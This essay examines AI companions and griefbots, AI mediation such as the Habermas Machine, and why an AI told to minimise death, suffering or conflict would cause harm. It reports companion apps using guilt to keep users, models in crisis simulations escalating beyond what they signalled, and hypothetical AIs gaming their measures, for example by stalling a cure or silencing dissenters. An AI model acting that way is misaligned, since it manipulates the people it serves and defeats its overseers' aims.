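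A better companion might succeed where these failed. Sam, for example, ran on GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. But Sam already expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of empathy may not be why it failed. Li suspects that people also need to give care, and the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. A company could design a chatbot that seemed to need looking after. Some Replika users already feel that their chatbot needs this, and Fang and colleagues cite research linking this feeling to emotional dependence and worse mental health.

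There is much less evidence about the people in Bloom's exception. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials with 190 participants. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, which would be a substantial benefit. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the agents could reduce loneliness enormously, have no effect or make it worse. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months, but they may have been healthier or more outgoing to begin with. Bloom's case for comforting people in this group is mostly moral, and it would be worth testing whether the comfort works.

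### Why lonely people might use chatbots more

In 2026 the polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those using AI companions also had human friends. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not.

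This could be true for at least three reasons. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. Chatbots may make people lonelier, perhaps by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Or something else may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. A girl whose family has just moved to a new town, for example, has lost her old friends and has many empty evenings. The survey results would look much the same in each case, and Gallup's researchers said they could not tell from them which explanation was right.

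Six in ten of the young people said they often or always scrolled online when they felt lonely. Those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. But people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often. When asked what helps, people may therefore mostly name what makes them feel better that evening, which fits Bloom's comparison of loneliness with boredom.

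Following the same people over time is more informative. Dunigan Folk, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). People who began to use chatbots more for company tended to feel more emotionally isolated later, and people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more later. The first link was small and disappeared when the researchers used a broader measure of social connection. Even when chatbot use comes first, it may not be the cause of the loneliness. A man whose marriage is failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel very lonely by June because of the marriage.

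*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app with many artificial personalities, for about a year. Continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and the researchers could only adjust for the dropouts statistically. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that well-being was lower among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions. If the companions are part of the cause, they may be most harmful to some of the people who seem to need them most.

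### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Replika grew out of a chatbot built to imitate a dead man. After Roman Mazurenko died in an accident in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on thousands of lines of his text messages so that it would answer in his style. Some of his friends found it comforting, while others were disturbed and refused to use it, according to Casey Newton's 2016 account in The Verge. Kuyda noticed that people mostly used the chatbot to tell Mazurenko things.

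*Griefbots*, or ghostbots, are now much easier to make. A customer supplies a description of the dead person and some of their old messages. The company gives these to a language model as instructions, or trains the model further on them, so that it writes replies the person could plausibly have written. With a few recordings, software can also copy the person's voice. Some services, such as HereAfter AI, instead interview people while they are alive and play back their recorded stories. The difference matters if a man asks his dead father, "Were you proud of me?", because a language model will probably say yes whatever the father thought, while a recording can only repeat what he said.

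Tonelli (2026), in *AI and the Changing Horizon of Human Meaning*, fears that ghostbots treat grief as purely negative. She thinks we risk judging experiences by their symptoms and ignoring their role in a person's whole life and inner growth. Andreescu (2025), in *Existence hacked*, argues more broadly that AI, by offering hope of "digital resurrection", gives people an illusory sense of safety about death while bringing them closer to confronting it.

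Tonelli does not explain what role grief plays, and the evidence that suffering makes people grow is weak. Her worry is more convincing if grief is a fitting response to a death, as many philosophers believe. But talking to a griefbot need not suppress grief. Jason Fagone reported in the San Francisco Chronicle that in 2020 Joshua Barbeau made a chatbot from the messages of his fiancée, Jessica, who had died eight years earlier. Barbeau knew he was talking to a program, and he felt that it helped him to say things to her that he had not stopped thinking about.

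Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, some to simulate the person they had lost and others just to have a listener. Many valued being able to talk without wearing anyone out. Interviews with ten people who chose to use a chatbot and agreed to discuss it cannot show how the average mourner would fare, or how these ten would have felt without one.

Grief researchers have ideas that support both sides. Many once thought that mourners had to detach themselves from the dead, but in *Continuing Bonds* (1996) Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued that it is normal to keep up a relationship with them. People talk to photographs and write letters to their dead parents, and a griefbot could be a new way of doing this. But the neuroscientist Mary-Frances O'Connor describes grieving as a kind of learning, in which the brain slowly stops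 expecting the person to come back. A griefbot that texts back every evening as someone's dead husband might interfere with that learning, while a photograph does not because it never answers.

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed in 1999 that mourners cope by moving back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with a changed life. If they are right, a griefbot's effect depends largely on how people use it. One long conversation to say goodbye could help someone face the loss, whereas talking to it every night for years could keep them from getting on with their life. A company that charges by the month would earn more from the nightly use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used guilt or other emotional pressure to get users to stay when they said goodbye. That pressure would be much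 harder to resist from a griefbot that spoke in a dead husband's voice.

Bloom's argument about loneliness does not carry over to grief, because a widow's grief cannot prompt her to repair her loss in the way that loneliness can prompt someone to find friends. If a griefbot harms her, it will probably be by stopping her from getting used to her husband's absence. To find out, researchers would have to follow mourners with and without griefbots for a year or more, and ask about their friendships, work and plans as well as how sad they feel. A questionnaire about sadness alone would miss the harm to a widow who felt better because part of her still expected her husband to come home.

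## Is conflict a problem to be solved?

Unlike loneliness or grief, a conflict needs at least two sides, and a remedy that suits one may be a defeat for the other. The kind of conflict also matters. Two villages that share a river might go to war over it, compete for its water or disagree about whether it is sacred. War is the easiest of the three to call a problem, because even the winner usually suffers heavy losses to get something a bargain could have provided.

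### Why both sides should prefer a bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when they know they will suffer losses. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side suffers losses worth 10. War is worth 50 to the stronger country (60% of 100, minus 10) and 30 to the weaker one (40% of 100, minus 10). Any split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. If it takes 60, each side gets 10 more than it could expect from a war.

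More generally, if country A wins with probability *p*, and war would cause the two sides losses worth *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal. That is worrying if AI reduces the losses from war. If robotic weapons cut each side's losses from 10 to 2, the range would shrink from 50–70 to 58–62.

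Fearon assumes that neither government likes gambling and that the two sides can divide the prize. The second assumption seems doubtful for a throne or a holy city, but governments can often add money or other concessions to a deal. President McKinley, for example, explored buying Cuba from Spain before the war of 1898. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really about trust. Two countries could toss a coin for a city, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

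So war is close to being a solvable problem, since a bargain could give the winner as much without the deaths. But a bargain that both sides prefer to war need not be fair. If a bully had a 95% chance of conquering its neighbour, and war had the same costs, every such bargain would give the bully at least 85% of what it wanted. Fearon notes that a small country may fight a war it expects to lose in order to show that it is hard to subjugate, as Finland did against the Soviet Union. An AI that prevented wars by persuading weak countries to surrender would save lives, but also reward countries for threatening others.

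### Secrets and bluffs

Governments know more than their opponents do about their own armies and how long they are willing to fight. Suppose that, in the dispute over the territory worth 100, the stronger country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the weaker one thinks it has a 60% chance. The first will want at least 70 and the second at least 50, which adds up to more than 100. They can't resolve the disagreement just by telling each other what they know, because each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

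Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

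AI could bring the two sides' estimates closer together by analysing satellite images or simulating battles. But as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, these failures come from incentives, not a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not fix them. An AI that is good at detecting bluffs might also be good at bluffing. A neutral AI mediator would face a similar difficulty. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each keep secret what an object is worth to them. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, no set of bargaining rules can ensure that every worthwhile sale takes place unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone is forced to trade. A mediator that could verify claims would do better. For example, two governments might let an AI inspect their secret weapons sites, report only whether either had broken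 a treaty, and delete everything else.

Extra information can even hurt the side that receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a small game in which a defender can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in, or decline to guess. The defender loses 10 if it guesses wrong, so without help it declines, and the attacker's best reply leaves it with 3. If an AI privately reveals the answer, guessing becomes the defender's best choice whatever the attacker does. The attacker knows about the AI, so it changes its move, and the defender ends up with 2. The AI would help more by staying silent, but the attacker has no reason to believe that it will. Real crises are much more complicated, but the game shows that better intelligence need not make a country safer.

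### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two governments can agree about everything relevant and still fight if one cannot trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose a disputed territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war now would settle who gets both. The rising country has a 20% chance of winning a war this year but will have an 80% chance next year. Its declining rival can expect 150 from fighting now (80% of 200, minus 10 in war losses). If it waits, the rising country can offer it the whole 100 this year, but next year will be strong enough to leave it only 10 (20% of 100, minus the same losses). Waiting therefore gives the declining country at most 110, so it attacks now.

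Both countries would prefer to give the declining country 80 each year. But no court can stop the rising country from demanding more once it is strong, so its promise is worthless. Fearon stresses that the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack. German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when they expected that a growing army would let Russia push harder in the Balkans.

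Advanced AI could make this problem much worse, because a country with a large lead in AI might become far stronger than its rivals within a few years. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state that would not use such an advantage to dominate others could convince a rival of this before the rival attacks. It could "tie its hands" by ensuring that it would lose something if it later broke its word, or accept a loss now that a would-be conqueror would not think worthwhile. Signals like these help if the rival is unsure of the leader's intentions. They do less to solve the problem in Fearon's model, where even a government with no wish for conquest would demand more once it could. Fearon suggests that a rising state might do better to give away some of its new strength, which in this case could mean sharing its AI systems.

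AI might also give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose a cyberattack could disable an enemy's defences, so that the stronger country wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and only 45% if it is attacked. The stronger country will then hold back only if its share is at least 65, and its rival only if that share is at most 55, so no split keeps both peaceful.

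AI might make promises easier to trust. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses *commitment devices*, which either penalise someone for breaking a promise or remove the option of breaking it, as a general does by burning his own boats. Software could watch for violations of a treaty and automatically pay compensation to the injured side. But each country would still have to trust that the other could not switch the software off.

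AI systems do not always do what they say they will, either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises in which AI models played the leaders of opposing states and signalled what they would do before acting. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time. At middle levels it went further than its signal 70% of the time, and at high levels 60%. An opponent who had learned to trust its signals at low levels would often have been misled as the crisis escalated. These were games, and the models, which included GPT-5.2, are no longer the best available. The results are still a reason to test how an AI behaves under pressure before letting it advise a government on threats.

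This approach is unlikely to remove every cause of war. Governments nearly always have secrets and lack a court to enforce their promises, yet they are usually at peace. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines which disputes end in war. Fearon also deliberately left out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others die in it.

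### What rivalry and opposition are good for

Jaspers counted struggle among the things nobody can remove from life, but several thinkers have gone further and argued that people are better off with some of it. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant described the "unsocial sociability" of human beings, who want company but also want everything their own way. He thought rivals rouse people from laziness, and that without them people would live like contented shepherds, as good-natured as their sheep, and never develop their talents. "Man wishes concord," he wrote, "but Nature knows better what is good for the race." He compared people in society to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked.

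Kant thought rivalry did the most good under laws that protect everyone's freedom. He did not defend war, but he expected its devastation to drive states into a league of nations. He worried, though, that human vitality might "fall asleep" in the resulting peace.

A critic could reply that this only praises healthy competition and argument, which do not need to hurt anybody. Kant's forest is an awkward image here, because trees that lose the race for light often die. But a man who comes last in a marathon is only a loser, meaning that he did not get what he wanted. He would be a victim if he had lost something he had a right to, for example because another runner had pushed him over. The benefits Kant describes require losers at most, and sometimes they do not require even losers, as when Gregor Mendel discovered the basic laws of heredity in a monastery garden without a rival.

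The German sociologist Georg Simmel thought that opposition helps hold relationships together. In *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904), he argued that a completely harmonious group could not exist and would be lifeless if it did. He also observed that we could not bear to live with tyrannical or obstinate people if we were unable to oppose them. A clerk with a domineering manager, for example, may keep her job because she can answer back and so does not feel completely crushed. This is a good reason to protect her right to object, but not to want domineering managers. If her manager became considerate, she would hardly miss the satisfaction of answering back. The critic's reply therefore works well against this part of Simmel's case, although making everyone considerate would mean changing people, not just settling their disputes.

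Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, thought conflict tends to strengthen a group when the two sides share basic values and when people have many different quarrels with different opponents. A woman who disagrees with her neighbour about taxes may work with him against a new road, so neither dispute divides the whole town. Conflict is more likely to tear apart a close-knit group, because its members tend to suppress quarrels and store up grievances, and when a fight finally starts they fight about all of them at once. Coser concluded that the danger comes from rigidity rather than from conflict itself, and that a society that suppresses conflict loses "a useful warning signal".

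This is similar to Bloom's argument about loneliness, and it has a similar limit, because a warning is useful only until people have a better one. Coser accepted that people fighting for a particular result can switch to another way of getting it. If an AI could find out what every worker in a factory wanted, and the owners then responded, the workers might not need to strike. But the workers would have a reason to exaggerate, just as governments do before a war. A strike costs them their wages, so it shows how much they care in a way that a survey does not. This is one case where argument may not be enough and somebody has to give something up in the conflict, though it does not have to involve violence.

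### Values that cannot all win

Some conflicts would continue even if everyone were honest and nobody wanted more than a fair share. In "On the Pursuit of the Ideal" (The New York Review of Books, 1988), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some great goods cannot exist together. Strict justice leaves no room for mercy, and "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". He thought these values conflict because of what they mean, so a world that reconciled them all would have replaced them with something else. Condorcet had predicted a harmonious world as well as the end of most causes of death, and Berlin thought the hope for harmony was incoherent.

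Berlin also thought it was dangerous to believe in a final solution to the problems of society, because someone who believes in one can justify any sacrifice to reach it, as he thought Lenin and Mao had. If everyone accepted the same goals, only questions of means would remain, and technology could resolve those. But he feared that people in such a society would no longer exercise their moral and spiritual imagination.

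Berlin describes a loss that remains after the argument is over, so he cannot be accused of merely praising argument. If one village dams the river, the other loses a shrine that cheap electricity will not replace. The people of that village have lost something even if the decision was fair, and they may well think they are victims too. An AI could help the villages understand exactly what each would lose, or find a site for the dam further from the shrine, but it could not give both everything they wanted.

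Some of Berlin's examples show this less well than others. One is an artist who creates a masterpiece while his family lives in squalor. That is partly a clash between art and money, so abundance would remove much of it, although his children might still want more of his time. Berlin does show why reasonable people may disagree, but a clash of values doesn't force them to. Everyone on a jury might face the same choice between justice and mercy and choose mercy. He also says that people can soften these clashes through compromise, and that the first public duty is to avoid extreme suffering, so he gives no reason to preserve war.

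In *Justice Is Conflict*, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire (1996) tried to say what justice could be if people will never agree on what is good. He held that neither the soul nor the city would ever reach the harmony under reason that Plato called justice, as long as people have different histories and imaginations. But nearly every society recognises a fair procedure, and its basic rule is to hear the other side. Hampshire thought we even learn to reason this way, by listening to adults argue when we are children and later taking both sides in our own heads.

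Hampshire gives the duel as an example of a fair procedure without much civility. The poet Alexander Pushkin died in one, and people have always felt that his death was different from Christopher Marlowe's in a brawl. A duel can be fair and still kill someone, so we must want more from a fair procedure than that it hears both sides. But Hampshire's account does not require anyone to die. He calls the duel only a partial analogy, and he contrasts argument in a court or parliament with domination by force.

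Hampshire's view does require people to take part. If an AI worked out the best decision about the river without listening to either village, the procedure would be unjust on his view even if the decision were right. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* objects that he never gives a convincing reason why everyone should accept the duty to hear the other side. A believer who is certain the river is sacred may see no point in listening to engineers. The paper suggests a better foundation, that all the parties to a dispute deserve an equal standing in the procedure. This seems right, and it explains why a village might resent even a wise decision that somebody else made for it.

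### Opponents who are not enemies

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe has defended *agonism*, the view that conflict between opponents who accept each other as legitimate is a permanent and valuable part of politics. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and *On the Political* (2005), she distinguished enemies, who try to destroy each other, from adversaries, who try to defeat each other but accept each other's right to exist and to try again. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. Mouffe thought that every consensus leaves somebody out. She argued that people who feel excluded may turn to extremists if the main parties offer no real choice, as she thought had happened in Austria after years of coalition government by the two largest parties.

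Mouffe would reject the idea that politics needs no losers, because an election that nobody could lose would offer no choice. The people she calls adversaries are opponents who can lose without becoming victims. This requires limits on what the winners may do, since a party that was banned from campaigning after losing an election would be a victim. Her view that extremism grows when parties offer too little choice is less convincing as a general rule. American parties have offered voters very different programmes for decades, yet many of their supporters have come to treat each other more like enemies. Clear choices may be good for democracy, but they evidently do not make people respect their opponents.

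### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI can help people disagree less without deciding for them. They built a system called the Habermas Machine to help small groups in the UK discuss subjects such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and climate change. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can make decisions legitimate.

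Each person first writes an opinion privately. One language model drafts several statements the whole group might endorse, and another predicts how much each member would like each draft. The system combines these predictions as if the members had voted, and shows the group the winning statements. The members then criticise the statement they are given, and the system uses their criticisms to write a better one. The researchers trained the system on people's ratings to maximise the group's approval.

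In all, 5,734 people took part. When participants compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the machine's about 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. That is a modest lead, and the human mediators were members of the public, not professionals. The revised statements included criticisms from the minority as well as the majority's view.

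Groups were also less divided after the mediation. The researchers measured agreement as the difference in size between the two sides, as a share of the whole group, so a three-to-two split scored 20% and a unanimous group scored 100%. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average, roughly equivalent to four people in every 100 moving from the smaller side to the larger. Tessler and colleagues found no such increase when people only read each other's opinions, so the mediation probably caused it. But a group can agree more and still be wrong, and the experiment could not show whether people would keep their new views when they next argued with their families, or accept a decision that left them worse off.

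### Should a mediator aim for agreement?

Critics have mostly objected to the goal, not the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of these objections. Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas never wanted people to organise discussion around reaching consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández pointed out that choosing what to maximise already involves a view about what discussion is for. He and Oleart also warned that treating political disagreement as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion.

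These are fair worries about a system trained to win approval. The easiest statement for both villages to endorse might be "The river matters to all of us", which is true but would not settle their dispute. The participants also wrote to a machine rather than to each other, so they had little chance to become the respectful adversaries Mouffe has in mind. But the critics have not shown that people do any better when they argue on their own, and the machine did give minorities some voice. Its statement could be a useful starting point for debate, as long as nobody treated it as the decision.

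*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, considers whether such a system could work for a whole country. It starts from a trilemma that the political scientist James Fishkin described in 1991: it is hard to combine wide participation, careful discussion and an equal say for everybody. A referendum lets millions take part, but few of them discuss the question carefully, while a citizens' assembly of 100 people discusses it well but leaves out everyone else. An AI mediator could read thousands of opinions and give each the same attention, but people or other systems would still have to do important tasks such as checking facts. The paper also acknowledges that researchers have done little to test how well language models perform such tasks.

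People may also not want to take part. In a survey experiment that Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch published in 2025, 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. They judged only a description, so trying a real system might change their minds. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) presents a more hopeful view, that AI could reduce conflicts and bring in marginalised groups. Those benefits depend on whether those groups trust the system enough to use it.

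Other designs represent several views instead of producing a single statement. On the online platform Pol.is, people vote on each other's short comments, and the platform maps the groups who tend to vote alike. The map can show where opposing groups agree while keeping their disagreements visible. *Habermolt* (2026) describes this approach and another that selects several statements in proportion to the views people hold, so a view shared by a fifth of the participants might get one statement out of five. Both fit Mouffe's idea of politics better than the Habermas Machine does.

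*Habermolt* proposes that each person have an AI representative to argue for them, since most people don't have time to read and answer thousands of opinions. A nurse who works nights could have her views represented in a debate she would otherwise miss. But if everyone sent a representative, the AIs would do all the listening, and the nurse would never have to hear from someone who disagreed with her. Her representative could partly fix this by bringing her the best argument against her views and asking her to reply.

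## What goes wrong if an AI is told to minimise death, suffering or conflict?

Critics of the Habermas Machine worried that its designers had trained it to win approval, which is not quite what people need from a mediator. That can do little harm while the machine only drafts statements that people are free to ignore. An AI that ran hospitals or a police force could do far more damage if it were told to minimise a single quantity. Hardly anyone would choose the world in which death, suffering or conflict is as low as possible, even though less of each sounds desirable.

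### The fewest deaths

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding, 1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a town with orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". When a salesman called Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid helping the police tells him that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids forbid anything that might injure anyone, and they operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, who built them after a war destroyed his planet, tries to stop them and fails. After his own operation, he says he is happy.

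The humanoids are ordered to obey people as well as keep them safe, but they put safety first whenever the two conflict. Adding a second value to an instruction therefore does little good unless the instruction also specifies when that value takes priority.

The humanoids are fictional, but they are right that ordinary life is dangerous. If nobody aged and everyone faced the yearly risk of death that healthy young adults face now, the average life would last about 1,400 years. Keeping everyone indoors and away from cars might cut that risk to a tenth and so raise the average to about 14,000 years. An AI told only to minimise death would have no reason to let anyone out. It would also keep treating people who had tired of life, like Elina Makropulos, who refused another dose of her elixir. It might even keep people unconscious in a vault if they still counted as alive.

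The result also depends on what the AI counts. If it counts deaths over all of time, the total equals the number of people who ever live, because everyone who can die eventually does. Curing a disease would only postpone deaths, so the AI could reduce the total only by preventing births. Killing all eight billion people tomorrow would prevent births as effectively as sterilising them. An instruction to make each person live as long as possible would avoid this outcome, but it would again lead the AI to keep everyone indoors.

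### The least suffering

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before anyone could give a machine such an instruction. Karl Popper suggested that ethics should aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" rather than the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people would suffer if they lived on, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and the ruler would have a duty under this principle to use it. Smart considered that wicked. He added that the principle might justify even a slightly painful murder, since a stab in the back hurts less than a lifetime of toothache and illness.

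Pearce, who accepts negative utilitarianism, has answered that nobody could plan the end of all life without causing great distress. His point is fair for human rulers, who would need helpers and might be found out, but weaker for an AI that could prepare in secret.

Popper had proposed two other principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who killed everyone would presumably be a tyrant. Smart thought this would not save Popper's view. If tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, that reason does not apply if everyone is dead. If it is wrong for some other reason, the rule against tyranny conflicts with the duty to minimise suffering, and someone who took that duty seriously would override the rule.

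The first half of this reply is convincing, and it matters for AI. If a rule exists only because it usually serves the target, it gives no protection when breaking it would serve the target better. The second half is weaker, because people can take suffering seriously and still think some acts are wrong however much suffering they prevent. Most doctors, for example, think it is wrong to kill a patient who wants to live, even to prevent suffering.

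An AI told to maximise total well-being could be as dangerous as one told to minimise suffering, because the total doesn't depend on whose well-being it is. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, considers a paradise in which nobody suffers. Traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone there and replace them with beings who would be slightly happier in total. Knutsson concludes that such arguments are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism.

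Another response is to change what counts as bad. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises negative utilitarianism to focus on needs rather than unpleasant feelings, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Because the dead have no needs, this change can help only if being killed itself counts as the frustration of a need.

### The least conflict

An AI could end most violence by threatening everyone with overwhelming force, or by persuading the weaker side in every dispute to surrender. If it were also told to minimise disagreement, it would have to change people's opinions or keep people apart so they couldn't argue.

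The measure of agreement that Tessler and colleagues used for the Habermas Machine shows how easily this could happen. If five people split three to two, a mediator could raise their score from 20% to 100% by finding a proposal that the two in the minority sincerely liked. It could also reach 100% by misleading those two about the question, or by dropping them from the group, since the remaining three already agree. The researchers did neither, and the measure was sensible for describing an experiment, but it would be terrible as a powerful AI's only goal.

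An AI that minimised conflict would also have a reason to bring about the uniformity Isaiah Berlin feared, because the surest way to prevent a clash of values is for everyone to have the same ones.

### Why an incomplete goal does harm

An AI given any of the three targets could sacrifice other things people care about, because the target leaves them out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) was among the first papers to state this problem as a theorem. In its model, a human cares about several features of the world, called *attributes*, and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so continually raising one attribute eventually lowers another. The human can describe only some of the attributes to a robot, which then raises its score on those as far as it can.

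The robot reaches its highest score only when every attribute the human forgot to mention is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could take resources from it, use them on an attribute that counts, and raise its score. It would do this because it has a use for the resources, not out of ill will.

Suppose a care home has 108 hours of staff time a day to divide between safety, outings and company. The value of each is the square root of the hours it gets, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. An AI takes over the rota with the single goal of making the residents safer.

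| Hours on safety | Hours on outings | Hours on company | Value of safety | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 49 | 3.2 | 17.2 |
| 36 | 36 | 36 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 108 | 0 | 0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

At first the AI helps, because the home had been spending too little time on safety. If the owners checked after it had moved 26 hours, they would be delighted. After that, each further hour it moves leaves the residents worse off, although the safety score keeps rising. The AI moves the last eight hours even though they add only 0.4 to safety and take away 4 in outings and company, because only safety counts towards its score.

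In this example, the worst that can happen to outings is that they stop. In a real home, an AI with no outings left to cancel could lock the doors and then sedate the residents to prevent falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if even one attribute left out of the goal can sink low enough, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can become, whichever attributes the goal includes. This requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds, for example, if each extra unit of a good adds less value than the last and always takes more than a negligible amount of resources to produce. In their own example, the designers of a video recommendation system care about advertising income, the quality of engagement, the variety of videos and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the designers put in the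 goal, the total value of all four eventually falls below where it started.

The theorem is weaker where goods do not compete. A malaria vaccine saves lives and takes very little from anything else people value, so an AI could prevent a great deal of malaria before it had to sacrifice anything important. The theorem also describes what happens if the AI never stops, whereas the care home benefited from the first 26 hours.

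### Holding things still and checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that its goal does not mention, so that every rise in its score is a real gain. In the care home, outings and company would keep their 49 hours each. Nothing could get worse, but the residents would also miss the improvement from 17.2 to 18. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is also hard to tell an AI to leave something alone when nobody has thought to list it.

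Their second remedy is for the human to check on the robot regularly and then change its goal or switch it off. At each check, the goal should include the attributes where a little more would do the most good. In the care home, that means starting with safety and stopping at 36 hours. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources, must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their ability to correct it. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

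Either remedy can improve things, but only using both is sure to reach the best outcome. In each round, the human names the attribute where extra time would do the most good and the one where it would do the least. The AI moves time between those two and leaves the others unchanged. In the care home, safety and outings would first settle at 29.5 hours each. The next round would move hours from company to one of them, and after several rounds all three would be close to 36. But the human has to know how much each attribute is worth at every stage, which is much of what he could not explain to the robot.

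### How bad an imperfect measure can be

Later research has asked when an imperfect measure does harm even if goods do not compete. It builds on *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus an error, and finds that the harm depends on how often very large errors occur. For example, if a health ministry ranks hospitals by survival rate and the errors are modest and follow a bell curve, the top hospital will probably still be a good one. But if a few hospitals achieve extraordinary rates by turning away the sickest patients, the hospitals with the highest scores may be worse than those ranked just below them.

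*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases in which optimising a measure further keeps helping from those in which it stops helping or does harm. So an imperfect target is not always disastrous. But it is difficult to know in advance which case applies, because the errors that matter occur at extreme scores, which nobody has seen until a system reaches them.

A small mistake in the goal can also have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a proof for an example in which the designers slightly reward something that is only a means. Suppose an AI earns 100 points for curing a disease and then needs 50 days to get as far with the next one. It also earns 5 points for each day that it has a promising treatment in trials. Finishing the cure earns about 2 points a day, while keeping the trial going forever earns 5. The AI therefore has a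 reason never to finish, even though the designers valued the cure twenty times as much as a day of trials.

The most alarming of these results is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which studies fixed goals that score only outcomes, not how the AI achieves them. People like such goals because they can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal of this kind produces a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The danger comes from the AI's competence. A humanoid robot that moves its joints at random will just fall over, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Limiting the AI's abilities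 by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, just as the care home would have done best with an AI that could move only 26 hours.

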